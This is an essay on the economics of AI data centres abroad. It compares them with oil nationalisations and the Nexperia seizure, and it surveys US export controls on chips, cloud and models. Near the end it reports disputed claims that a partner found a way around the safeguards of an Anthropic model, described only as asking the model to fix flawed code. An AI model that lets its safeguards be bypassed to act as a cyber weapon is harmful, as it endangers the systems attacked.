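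Eden and colleagues review several cases. Vachani studied how the Indian government treated American, British and other European subsidiaries from 1973 to 1985, and distinguished the result of a single negotiation from the trend over many. Over the long run, companies with more advanced technology and larger investments were better able to keep their terms. Bennett and Sharpe found that the Mexican government had the most power over foreign carmakers when they were seeking entry to its market. The carmakers' power grew later, because local suppliers and dealers depended on them and they could promise new technology.

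A mining company's main contribution is often the mine, which stays behind if the company leaves, whereas a car company's contribution includes future models, which the host gets only if the company stays. Some resource companies have also been able to withhold future investment. Oil companies defeated Canada's National Energy Program in the 1980s by moving drilling rigs abroad, cancelling new projects and enlisting the American government.

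Eden and colleagues keep Vernon's analysis of goals, resources and constraints but drop the assumption that the host always gains. In their version, companies and governments bargain repeatedly over many policies, and the obsolescing bargain is a special case. I think this makes the model more realistic but much less predictive, though it describes the AI industry well.

### A mine and a cluster of chips

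A cluster of AI chips is more like a Mexican car plant than a copper mine, because its owner has to keep bringing in new technology. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy give three to six years for replacing chips and servers. If a $4 billion cluster lasts four years and the $4 billion mine lasts 30, and each cost is spread evenly over the asset's life, the mine's book value after two years is about $3.7 billion and the cluster's is $2 billion.

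The cluster also falls behind newer ones. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If sales keep growing at that pace, the world's total stock will eventually grow at about the same rate. A cluster that starts with 2% of the world's computing power would then have 0.8% after one year and 0.32% after two.

| Years after opening | Value of the mine | Value of the cluster | Cluster's share of world compute |
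|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4.0 billion | $4.0 billion | 2% |
| 1 | $3.9 billion | $3.0 billion | 0.8% |
| 2 | $3.7 billion | $2.0 billion | 0.32% |
| 3 | $3.6 billion | $1.0 billion | 0.13% |
| 4 | $3.5 billion | $0 | 0.05% |

These figures are illustrative. A shortage can keep old chips valuable for longer than the accounts suggest, and a much better new chip can cut their price quickly. But the gap between the two assets is large enough that it would remain even if the figures were substantially wrong. A mine with 2% of world copper output would still have almost 1.9% after two years if the market grew by 3% a year.

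The 2% starting share is realistic for a large public programme. In *Datacenter Delusions* (2025), Leicht expected the European Union's planned "gigafactories" and France's own projects together to make up perhaps 2% of global compute in early 2027. The gigafactories have since fallen behind schedule, and Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy reported in June 2026 that construction had not begun.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy suggest that a country with even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute could do real harm to others if it could credibly threaten to take that compute offline. This is plausible for a host that keeps adding chips. But a host that carried out the threat would probably stop receiving new chips, and if global compute grew at the rate Epoch AI reports, the host's share would then shrink by 60% a year.

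### When seizing a data centre would pay

A host country gains from seizing a cluster only if the cluster's remaining value exceeds the value of the future chip supply it would lose. The cluster's value should exclude any tax or computing time the host would have received anyway, and the value of the lost chips should be net of their price, since a country that cannot buy chips keeps the money it would have spent on them.

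Suppose a government seizes the $4 billion cluster after two years and gains $2 billion. It had planned to buy $3 billion of chips a year for the next five years and expected $1.30 of benefit from each dollar spent. Losing that supply costs it $0.9 billion a year, or $4.5 billion in all, which is more than twice what it gained. But if the government thinks there is only a 40% chance that suppliers will cut it off, the expected loss falls to $1.8 billion and the seizure looks slightly profitable. Whether a government holds back therefore depends partly on how likely it thinks punishment is.

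The oil states of the 1970s had less to fear than countries that host AI chips today, because they could hire engineers and buy pumps from several countries, whereas the United States can block sales of most advanced AI chips by itself. Leicht says a host that seized its imported chips in ordinary times would be committing "strategic suicide". He makes an exception for a real escalation between the United States and China, when a couple of million high-end chips in a third country might matter.

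If a war stopped chip production in Taiwan, the host would have more reason to seize the chips already installed. Their value would jump because nobody could easily replace them, and at the same time the host would have little future supply left to lose.

An ordinary boom in demand for AI would be less dangerous to foreign investors than an oil price spike. High oil prices raise the value of this year's output, and they may have fallen by the time the government feels the loss of the company's skills. High demand for computing raises the value of the installed chips, but probably also that of the chips the host wants to buy next year.

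*A Theory of Expropriation and Deviations From Perfect Capital Mobility* (1982) presents a model in which investors foresee seizure by the host government and change their plans to avoid it, so the host can lose investment without seizing anything. An AI company that distrusted a government could keep its newest chips and best models elsewhere, or rent space in a data center that someone else paid for.

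In many sovereign AI projects there is no foreign owner to expropriate, because the host buys the chips itself. The Emirati company G42, for example, was to buy and run the American chips in the deal that Washington and Abu Dhabi announced in May 2025. The host then has the sunk capital, so the obsolescing bargain is reversed and bargaining power shifts to the supplier. Before the purchase, a government can compare suppliers or wait. Afterwards it has a data centre full of one company's equipment and engineers trained on that company's software, and it will need new chips within a few years.

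### What a host can charge for speed

A host government has the most bargaining power before construction, as Mexico did with the carmakers, provided it has something companies want. At present, they want electricity delivered quickly. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy modelled the same 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries over a twelve-year life. For an American site, they estimate that a one-year delay costs about $550 million, or 5.5% of the project's roughly $10 billion life-cycle value. A working data centre of that size can bring in nearly $200 million a month at first, and a delay postpones that income.

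Delay costs more than most of the things governments compete on. Doubling the price of electricity would cost the same American project $441 million, and losing typical state tax breaks would cost it $338 million. The model uses mostly public data and many debatable assumptions, so its ranking of these costs is more reliable than any single figure.

Going from project approval to the first running chips takes an estimated 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These estimates leave out early planning and land permits, and the Emirati one predates the war with Iran. Emirati officials can tell state-owned utilities to prioritize AI projects, while German developers have to wait for space on one of Europe's most congested grids. In the model, India would rise from fifth place to second if it built a year faster.

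The model also gives a rough estimate of what a government could ask for in return. A 5% rise in revenue adds about 8.5% to the project's value, so giving away 1% of its capacity should cost about 1.7% of that value. A company that gained a year could therefore give away roughly 3% of its capacity for the life of the data centre and still break even. The company would want a better deal than that, but 3 megawatts of a 100-megawatt site would be a useful amount of computing for a country's universities, and the government would not have to buy the chips.

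A government can demand more in return for speed only if it is fast compared with the company's other options. If Germany cut its timeline from 42 months to 30, it would still be slower than the United States, so it could ask more only of companies that have to be in Germany. Threatening other companies with delay achieves nothing, because they will go elsewhere.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy recommend fast-track reviews for projects that use clean energy, invest in the grid or make tax commitments, and they advise against subsidising an industry that is already profitable. Any such conditions must be in the first agreement. *Obsolescence of the obsolescing bargain*, a paper on natural resource contracts, warns that investment treaties now protect investors from renegotiation, so governments must get the original contract right and provide for later events. For a data centre, the obvious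 later event is replacing the chips. A government could require a share of each new generation of chips for public use, or provide the grid connection in stages as the company meets its commitments.

### Power plants, grid links and buildings

Some parts of a data centre do lose value slowly, like a mine. About 80% of the capital cost goes on chips and other computing equipment, according to Bank of America figures that Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy cite. The rest pays for construction, cooling, electrical systems and generators. In a $4 billion project that is $800 million, and if those parts last 30 years, they are still worth about $700 million when the first chips wear out.

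Power plants fit Vernon's pattern best. A large plant that a foreign company builds for its data centre can also supply homes and factories, so a government that took it over would have something useful even if every chip left the country. Governments have often taken over infrastructure, which includes utilities and accounts for about 13% of recorded takeovers in developing countries between 1922 and 2006. Smaller gas turbines give a government less leverage because the owner can move them and, while turbines are scarce, easily sell them.

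A grid link is just as immobile, but the host's own utility often owns it, so the government's power comes from setting the price and conditions of supply. Electricity is less than 5% of revenue in the model's baseline for an American site, so an operator with working chips would keep running them even at a much higher tariff. Raising the tariff after the investment is made would be a form of the renegotiation Vernon described. The building is worth less to a government by itself, since a hall designed for AI chips has little use without them.

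A data-centre operator gets a new chance to leave each time it replaces its chips, every three to six years, whereas a mine owner may have to put up with a bad tax for decades. The operator stays mainly because of the site's power supply. If moving meant a year without computing, the operator of a 100-megawatt site would lose about $550 million, and the host could charge it nearly that much to stay. A careful operator would avoid most of the loss by building the new site before closing the old one. The host's leverage would also shrink if grid connections became easier to get in neighbouring countries.

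## What happened when states took over industries they could not yet run

When governments seized oilfields in the twentieth century, how well they ran them depended mostly on whether they had people who could run the industry, transport and customers, and on how much harm the former owner could do in return. Mexico and Iran both lacked engineers and faced boycotts, but Mexico's industry kept going while Iran's almost stopped.

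### Mexico and Iran under boycott

On 18 March 1938 Mexico's president, Lázaro Cárdenas, expropriated the foreign companies that produced nearly all of the country's oil, after they defied a wage award that the Supreme Court had upheld. Most of the foreign engineers left. Mexican workers, many of them suddenly promoted, kept the wells and refineries running with improvised parts. The companies refused to carry Mexican oil in their tankers, threatened to sue its buyers and pressed American manufacturers not to sell Mexico equipment. Output fell from about 47 million barrels in 1937 to about 39 million in 1938, and exports fell by a larger proportion.

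Mexico got through the boycott partly because it could use much of the oil itself. Its railways, cars and factories were burning more each year, so the new state company, Pemex, had customers the former owners could not scare off. Pemex also sold to Germany, Italy and Japan until the war closed those markets. But the war helped Mexico because Washington wanted it as an ally and would not back the oil companies to the end. In 1942 most of the American companies' claims were settled for about $24 million, a small fraction of what they had asked for. In 1947 Mexico agreed to pay $81 million plus interest for Mexican Eagle, the largest producer, which Shell controlled.

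When Iran nationalised the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company in 1951, it gained the world's largest refinery, at Abadan, but the company's British staff refused to work for the new owner, and the last of them left that October. Iranian engineers could run the refinery well enough to supply the home market. It was harder to export oil, because Iran had no tanker fleet and the few companies that dominated the world oil trade would not buy from it. In June 1952 British forces made the tanker *Rose Mary*, which was carrying Iranian oil, sail into Aden, where a court ruled that the oil belonged to Anglo-Iranian.

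After Iran nationalized its oil, output fell from about 660,000 barrels a day in 1950 to under 30,000 in 1952. The big companies pumped more in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Iraq, so their customers faced little shortage. In August 1953 a coup backed by American and British intelligence overthrew the prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh, and the next year a consortium of Western companies took over production. Iran kept legal title to its oil and got half the profits, roughly what Saudi Arabia had won in 1950 without losing any output. Anglo-Iranian, soon renamed BP, also lost, going from owning the whole business to holding 40% of the consortium.

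Two decades later the shah tried again, this time claiming that Iranians had the skills to run the fields. In January 1973 he decided to turn the National Iranian Oil Company from an observer into an operator that set output and prices. Mahdavi (2020), in *The Dynamics of Nationalization in Pahlavi Iran*, a chapter of *Power Grab*, used BP's revenue projections to estimate what Iran would have earned without the change. Iran earned more at first, but it had not secured control over the sale of its oil, and in 1976 the international companies retaliated by cutting off its access to the world market. John Duffield, reviewing the book in Bauerle Danzman's *Book Review Roundtable*, notes that the companies did not manage to neutralise Iraq's takeover in the same way, and that Mahdavi's theory does not explain the difference. Iran's experience suggests that a state can learn to produce oil and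 still depend on the firms that sell it.

### Venezuela before and after it lost its engineers

Venezuela's takeover in 1976 met little resistance. Venezuelans already held nearly all the jobs in the industry, and the foreign companies accepted about $1 billion, far less than they thought their assets were worth. They signed contracts to keep providing technical help and buying much of the oil. The new state company, PDVSA, kept the old firms largely intact as subsidiaries, so most teams stayed together. Output had already dropped from 3.7 million barrels a day in 1970 to about 2.4 million, because companies that expected to lose their fields had stopped investing. By the late 1990s PDVSA had raised it to more than 3 million, with help from foreign partners it had invited back.

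PDVSA then lost much of its expertise within a few months. In December 2002 many of its managers and engineers joined a general strike meant to force out President Hugo Chávez, and output fell from about 3 million barrels a day to well under 1 million. Chávez dismissed about 18,000 people, more than 40% of the workforce. Output recovered during 2003, although outside agencies estimated a much smaller recovery than the government reported.

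In 2007, with its state oil company PDVSA weakened, Venezuela's government ordered the foreign partners in four heavy-oil projects to hand PDVSA at least 60% of each. Total and Statoil, Norway's state oil company, accepted smaller stakes, while Chevron and BP kept the minority stakes they already had. ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips left and went to arbitration, in which private judges decide a dispute under a contract or an investment treaty. Tribunals awarded ExxonMobil $908 million in 2011 and $1.6 billion in 2014, though a review committee annulled most of the second award. ConocoPhillips won about $2 billion in 2018 and about $8.7 billion in 2019.

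A tribunal cannot make a state pay, so the winning company has to find the state's commercial property abroad and ask a local court to seize it. ConocoPhillips did this in 2018, when it won court orders over PDVSA's oil stocks and terminals in the Dutch Caribbean. The orders disrupted Venezuelan exports, and PDVSA agreed to pay ConocoPhillips's first award in instalments. By 2020 Venezuela produced only about half a million barrels a day. The dismissals of PDVSA staff cannot explain all of that decline, but they left the company with far fewer experienced people to deal with the underinvestment, debt and American sanctions that came later.

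### Saudi Arabia and Norway

Saudi Arabia bought Aramco in steps over seven years and paid its four American owners the book value of their assets. Under terms agreed in 1976, the companies kept running the fields for a fee of 21 cents a barrel and sold 80% of the oil. They therefore earned more if the oil kept flowing, and a boycott would have hurt them first. Saudi output rose from 7.6 million barrels a day in 1973 to about 10 million in 1980. Aramco had also been training Saudis for decades. Ali al-Naimi, who joined in 1947 as an office boy and studied geology in the United States at the company's expense, became its first Saudi president in 1984. This approach was slow, and American firms still ran much of the business a decade after the state bought its first share.

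Norway built its state oil company from scratch, without seizing foreign companies' assets. Its parliament founded Statoil in 1972, three years after Phillips Petroleum found the country's first big oilfield. Foreign companies badly wanted exploration licences, and the government used these to get them to train the new firm. In 1973 Statoil got half of the Statfjord field, which Mobil ran, and an option to take over as operator later. Statoil did so in 1987, after more than a decade of watching Mobil at work. Foreign partners also often paid Statoil's share of exploration costs.

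From the late 1970s, the Norwegian government favoured companies that did research in Norway when it awarded new oil licences. Some companies signed technology agreements promising to do at least half of the research for a Norwegian field inside the country, and they kept such promises because they wanted the next licence. Norway's success is weaker evidence for this method than it looks, because the country had advantages that most oil states lacked, including a shipbuilding industry, competent officials and laws from the early 1900s that let the state reclaim waterfalls from private power companies after several decades.

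| Case | Skilled staff | Transport and buyers | Former owner's power to retaliate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico, 1938 | Few | Few abroad, growing at home | Strong at first, weaker in wartime | Output down about a sixth, then recovery |
| Iran, 1951 | Few | Almost none abroad | Very strong | Output down more than 95% |
| Iran, 1973 | More, by the shah's account | Depended on the companies | Strong | Higher income, then loss of sales |
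| Venezuela, 1976 | Many | Contracts with the old owners | Weak | Stable, later growth |
| Venezuela, 2003–07 | Lost in mass dismissals | Its own customers | Moderate, through arbitration | Recovery, then long decline |
| Saudi Arabia, 1973–80 | Growing | Old owners sold the oil | Weak, since they still profited | Output up about a third |
| Norway, from 1972 | Trained on the job | Open market | No seizure | Statoil became a capable operator |

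### What state ownership did to performance and income

National oil companies now produce more than half of the world's oil and gas, the equivalent of about 85 million barrels of oil a day, according to NRGI's *Massive and Misunderstood*. *Efficiency of National Oil Companies (NOCs) and some implications for GOM exploration*, by Hartley, Medlock and Eller, compares 78 state and private companies from 2002 to 2004. It scores each company from 0 to 1 by how close its revenue came to that of the companies that earned the most from a given number of employees and given reserves of oil and gas. On average, a private company that sold as much refined product as it pumped would score about 0.47, and a fully state-owned one about 0.23.

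A second method, which allows for bad luck and errors in the data, helped explain the gap between state and private companies. In a private company, 10% more staff was associated with about 4% more revenue. In a fully state-owned company the figure was a little over 1%, which suggests that governments were using the companies to provide jobs. Selling fuel cheaply at home also cut revenue. According to Hart Energy, the researchers estimated that state companies were on average 60% to 65% as efficient as the private majors, and those that had to subsidise fuel were only 35% as efficient.

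Revenue measures don't reliably distinguish a badly run company from one whose government wants something other than revenue. In 2004 Saudi Aramco earned 40 cents per barrel of its reserves while ExxonMobil earned $12.26, mostly because Saudi Arabia has enormous reserves and deliberately limits production. Revenue per employee can instead make a company look better run than it is. PDVSA earned almost $2 million per employee in 2004, four times as much as Pemex and more than Statoil. It had dismissed more than 40% of its staff a year earlier, which raises revenue per employee immediately, while the damage from losing experienced engineers appears later.

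State companies can improve. Hartley and Medlock (2013), in *Changes in the Operational Efficiency of National Oil Companies*, followed 61 companies from 2001 to 2009 and found that the state-owned ones were less efficient than the others but improved faster. Partial privatisation seemed to help. Wolf and Pollitt, in *Privatising National Oil Companies*, also found that performance improved around the time of 60 share offerings by 28 state companies, although governments may have chosen to sell shares in companies that were already improving.

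State oil companies also vary widely around the average. *Oil and Governance* (2012), a book edited by David Victor, David Hults and Mark Thurber, examined fifteen of them. Statoil and Brazil's Petrobras performed well, while the companies of Iran and Nigeria did poorly. Companies did worse when governments used them to hand out jobs and cheap fuel, or when several ministries gave them conflicting orders. Peter Nolan and Thurber argue in the same book that states tend to leave oil to private companies while the risk of failure is high, and to take over once the geology and technology are familiar. AI could take a long time to reach that stage, because each new generation of chips and models brings new technology to learn.

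The best case for nationalisation is that an inefficient state company can still leave the government richer. Suppose a private company earns $10 billion above its costs and pays half to the government. If a state company earned only $6.5 billion from the same fields, the government would still gain $1.5 billion. But that gain would vanish if the government could collect at least 65% from the private company in tax, and Norway taxes oil profits at 78%. Nationalisation therefore offers most to governments that cannot tax well, which are often the ones least able to run an oil company.

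The evidence on income mostly supports the case for nationalisation. In *NOCs, Oil Revenues, and Leadership Survival*, Mahdavi (2020) compared countries and found that governments that took over operations captured more of their oil revenue, and that their leaders stayed in power longer. Because leaders tend to nationalise when prices are high, some of that income might have come anyway. The comparison with BP's projections helps address this because it covers the same country in the same years. Mahdavi also finds that insecure leaders are the most likely to take over operations, as they need money quickly and may not be in office when output declines. In Hartley, Medlock and Eller's model of a state company, political pressure for cash similarly raises output and employment at first and lowers both later.

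### The Dutch intervention in Nexperia

In 2025 the Netherlands took control of a foreign-owned chipmaker and ran into several of the problems that the oil states had faced. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes simple chips for products such as car brakes and electric windows, not the advanced chips that run AI. The Chinese company Wingtech had bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion). On 30 September 2025 the economy minister invoked the Goods Availability Act for the first time since 1952. He did so because, according to the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, had allegedly been moving assets, money and technology improperly to a foreign entity, which threatened Europe's supply of chips.

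The state's order let the minister block or reverse Nexperia's decisions, and for a year the company needed permission to move parts of the business or dismiss executives, according to Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025). A week after the order, an Amsterdam court acting on a request from members of Nexperia's board suspended Zhang and placed all but one of the company's shares under a trustee. The government says it had no part in that case. Wingtech lost control of Nexperia's European business even though the state did not take ownership.

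China responded by going after the part of the company that the Dutch could not reach. Nexperia made wafers, the discs of silicon that carry the chips, in Hamburg and Manchester, and sent them to China for cutting, packaging and testing. A factory in Dongguan handled about 70% of its shipments, according to its Chinese unit (*Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*, Yicai Global, 2026). On 4 October China's commerce ministry banned the export of finished Nexperia parts, and the Chinese unit told its employees to ignore orders from the Netherlands, according to CEPA. Li Xing, a Chinese professor of international relations, told Reuters that the Dutch "only took over an office building" (carried by The Jerusalem Post). That was an exaggeration, since the Dutch also had the European wafer plants and engineers, but carmakers cannot use wafers until they are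 packaged.

The chips cost a fraction of a cent each, yet the shortage forced Nissan and Honda to cut production and led the German supplier Bosch to reduce working hours at its factories. Nexperia has only about 5% of the market for this type of car chip by revenue, according to S&P Global (2025), but a much larger share by number of chips sold. Carmakers could not quickly switch to other chips because they have to test each new part, and approval could take up to a year. Toyota was better prepared because it had told its suppliers after the 2011 earthquake to hold several months of stock.

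China let some exports resume in November, after a trade deal with the United States, and on 19 November the Dutch minister suspended the order. The dispute continued because the court's measures stayed in place. Nexperia's overseas operations stopped sending wafers to the Chinese unit, and in March 2026 the Dutch headquarters disabled the IT accounts of all the unit's employees, according to Tom's Hardware's *Wingtech posts $1.3 billion loss and faces Shanghai delisting*. The employees lost their email and the software that ran their accounts and orders.

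Each half of Nexperia has since been replacing what the other supplied. The Chinese unit announced in August 2026 that it had rebuilt a domestic wafer supply after 330 days, DIGITIMES reported in *Nexperia China rebuilds 12-inch local supply chain after 330 days* (2026). The Dutch side has expanded packaging in Malaysia and the Philippines to about 55 billion chips a year, roughly half of what the whole company once shipped. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $389 million, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia grows revenue for another quarter without its Chinese units* (2026). That is about a quarter less than the company averaged per quarter in 2024, before it split.

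Wingtech and Nexperia are still in court. Wingtech is seeking 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) and the return of its control of Nexperia from a court in Dongguan, which has frozen 2.1 billion yuan of assets. Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and others (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*). In November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw its Chinese claims or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech says the order has no effect in China (Global Times, 2026, *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*).

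Nexperia recorded $1.18 billion in one-off losses for 2025 after losing its Chinese units (Evertiq, *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units*, 2026). Wingtech has suffered more, with revenue falling by 93% in the first nine months of 2026 (Yicai Global, *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*, 2026). Nexperia's interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, still thinks the company could reunite with its Chinese operations, and says Wingtech should be compensated if the split becomes permanent (TechNode, *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations*, 2026).

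The Dutch government can argue that it got what it wanted, since the wafer plants and the technology stayed in Europe. But carmakers bore much of the harm, and the order lasted only seven weeks. The case also gives a rough idea of how long it takes to replace a missing stage of production. Each side needed most of a year, even though the technology was old and cheap and there was plenty of money and customers.

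### What a government would hold after seizing a data centre

A government that seized a foreign-run data centre would get the land, the building, the cooling equipment, the grid connection and the chips, though the chips lose value quickly. Some of the local technicians would probably stay.

A government that seized a foreign cloud company's data centre would not get the system that runs it. Large cloud companies manage their data centres remotely, using their own software and control rooms in several countries. They could cancel the local staff's accounts, much as Nexperia's headquarters did, and much faster than Anglo-Iranian could organise a boycott. Customers' files and any model weights are usually encrypted, so the government could not read them without the keys. Those files might include its own if its ministries or hospitals used the same cloud.

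The paying customers would leave as well. A foreign bank that rents computing power from Microsoft has a contract with Microsoft, which can often move the work to another country. The government would be in Iran's position in 1951, with a working plant and nobody abroad to sell to. But like Mexico in 1938, it might have enough demand at home. Its universities and public services could run open-weight models on the chips without any foreign company's permission.

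Whether a government could run a data centre it had seized would depend on the type of chip inside. Nvidia's chips run on software that anyone can download, and many engineers outside the company know how to use them. Staff with full access to the machines could erase the disks and start again. Google and Amazon also fill data centres with chips of their own design, which hardly anyone outside those companies has installed or repaired. A government that seized those chips might get very little use out of them.

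Even with familiar chips, the new operators would need spare parts and practice. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, mostly because of hardware faults. Failures are less disruptive when a model is answering users' questions, because one failed machine does not stop the rest. Still, a government without a stock of spare parts would have fewer working chips each month, and suppliers would have good reason to refuse to sell it replacements.

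Norway's approach to Statfjord would suit a data centre better than seizure would. The contract could put local engineers in the operator's control room from the first day and set a date for them to take over. It could also require the operator to leave copies of the management software and the keys to public data with a third party in the country. The foreign company might accept those terms before it builds if it wants the site badly enough. But the host country would still depend on that company, or on a competitor, for the next generation of chips.

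## How foreign governments can cut off chips, clouds and models

A country that buys chips or AI models abroad depends on the supplier's government as well as the supplier. The United States can cut off a foreign buyer at five points.

| Point of control | What the buyer loses | Who decides | How soon it hurts | What the buyer can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export licences | New chips from American companies | Commerce Department | Months to years | Negotiate terms; run old chips for longer |
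| Foreign direct product rule | New chips made in other countries | Commerce Department | Months to years | Very little |
| Software and servicing | Updates and repairs for installed chips | Commerce Department and the vendor | Weeks to months | Stock spare parts; keep copies of software |
| Cloud access | Rented computing power | Commerce, the Treasury or the cloud company | Days to months | Keep data and a second provider at home |
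| Model access | Answers from a model on its developer's servers | Commerce or the developer | Hours | Keep a second supplier and a downloaded model |

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces regulations that require companies to get a licence before sending certain goods, software and technology abroad.

### New chips

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. It sent private notices to the chip designers Nvidia and AMD in late August and issued public rules on 7 October, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). BIS uses these notices, which lawyers call "is-informed" letters, to tell individual companies that certain sales now need a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without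 the public comment period that normally comes before a rule.

American controls on chip exports depend on who owns the buyer as well as where the chips are going. BIS (2026) confirmed in guidance issued on 31 May that exporters need a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose parent is headquartered, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Exporters need one to supply a Chinese-owned data centre in Brazil, for example.

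The broadest version of these controls never took full effect. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule. It sorted countries into three tiers, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, got preferential access to chips. Countries under arms embargoes could get almost none. Everyone else faced a cap, which for most countries was about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips over three years. By the end of 2025, OpenAI alone had 34 times that much computing power. Poland and Portugal, both NATO members, were in the capped group with India and the United Arab Emirates.

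The rule also put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time. Most of its requirements were due to start on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier BIS announced it would not enforce them, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS did not formally rescind most of the rule until November 2026. For 18 months, governments in the capped group knew that the caps were suspended but not what would replace them.

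A middle power can bargain for better treatment. The United Arab Emirates, for example, accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China in return for chips.

### Chips made outside the United States

Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States applies its export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. Every leading chip factory uses some American equipment or software, so the rule covers nearly all advanced chips, including those a buyer orders directly from a factory in Taiwan.

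In 2020 Washington applied a version of the rule to the Chinese company Huawei, and TSMC stopped making chips for it. Huawei had provided about 14% of TSMC's revenue in 2019. In 2023 BIS added two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries to its list, and after that foundries needed an American licence to supply them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

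The diffusion rule extended US controls on AI chips made abroad with American technology to shipments anywhere in the world. BIS kept that part when it rescinded most of the rest, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). To escape these controls, a country would need a chip industry free of American tools, which China has spent years and a great deal of money trying to build. The Netherlands and Japan have somewhat more room to bargain because they make machines that chip factories need, and the Dutch have negotiated with Washington over what ASML may sell.

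### Chips already installed

Export controls also cover software and servicing, so Washington could make it harder to keep existing chips running. It has been cautious about doing so. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, even data centres that received chips without the required licence may keep using and servicing them "until further notice". BIS could therefore withdraw this permission later.

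If a foreign government cut off updates and new parts, chips already installed would keep running for a while. An operator with a stock of parts would have time to negotiate, unlike a user of a remote model.

### Rented computing power

For years, companies that could not buy advanced chips could often rent them. The US Bureau of Industry and Security had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Chinese companies could therefore train models on Nvidia chips in Malaysia without importing any. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the Justice Department is investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents out computing power in this way, over suspicions that it also diverted chips to China.

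A new American rule limiting such rentals took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under arms embargoes. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million points on the scale BIS uses to rate processing power. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of those chips, half the number SK Telecom used to train A.X K1. BIS counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by splitting the work between them.

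The rule also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after buying its chips. Operators that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS is relying on these operators needing the next generation of chips.

The rule's second part matters more to middle powers with no Chinese customers. Exporters now need a licence to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the commerce secretary sees a higher risk of diversion. Sales to qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports them. An American-owned data centre in Malaysia can therefore get chips more easily than a Malaysian-owned one, which makes it harder for Malaysia to own its computing power.

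The five governments had no formal chance to object before the rule took effect. BIS issued it as an "interim final rule", which let the bureau skip most of the usual process (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Comments are open until 19 January 2027. According to BIS's announcement (BIS 2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, so a government that wants an exemption may need allies in several parts of Washington.

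Sanctions are a faster way to stop a cloud service. American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. EU sanctions can also lead American companies to cut off customers. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, days after the EU imposed sanctions on the refiner. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week later.

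### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to provide its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). This included foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, unless they were permanent residents.

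Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because a French engineer on a temporary visa in California also counted as foreign. Within hours the company switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, though its older models kept working. Customers who used the two models through other companies' cloud platforms also lost access, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that these customers usually had no right to compensation.

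The two sides disagreed about what had prompted the order. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a way around Fable's safeguards that was serious enough to make the model a working cyber weapon. He said Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, according to Rozenshtein's Lawfare article *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

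Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had seen evidence only of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The technique had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. The American government and Britain's AI Security Institute had both helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch.

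Outsiders could not easily judge who was right. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over another matter, and the government reportedly did not plan to apply the same controls to similarly capable models. Rozenshtein wrote that, at worst, the order looked from Anthropic's side like part of a campaign to punish the company. The reason made no practical difference to users in Canada or Japan.

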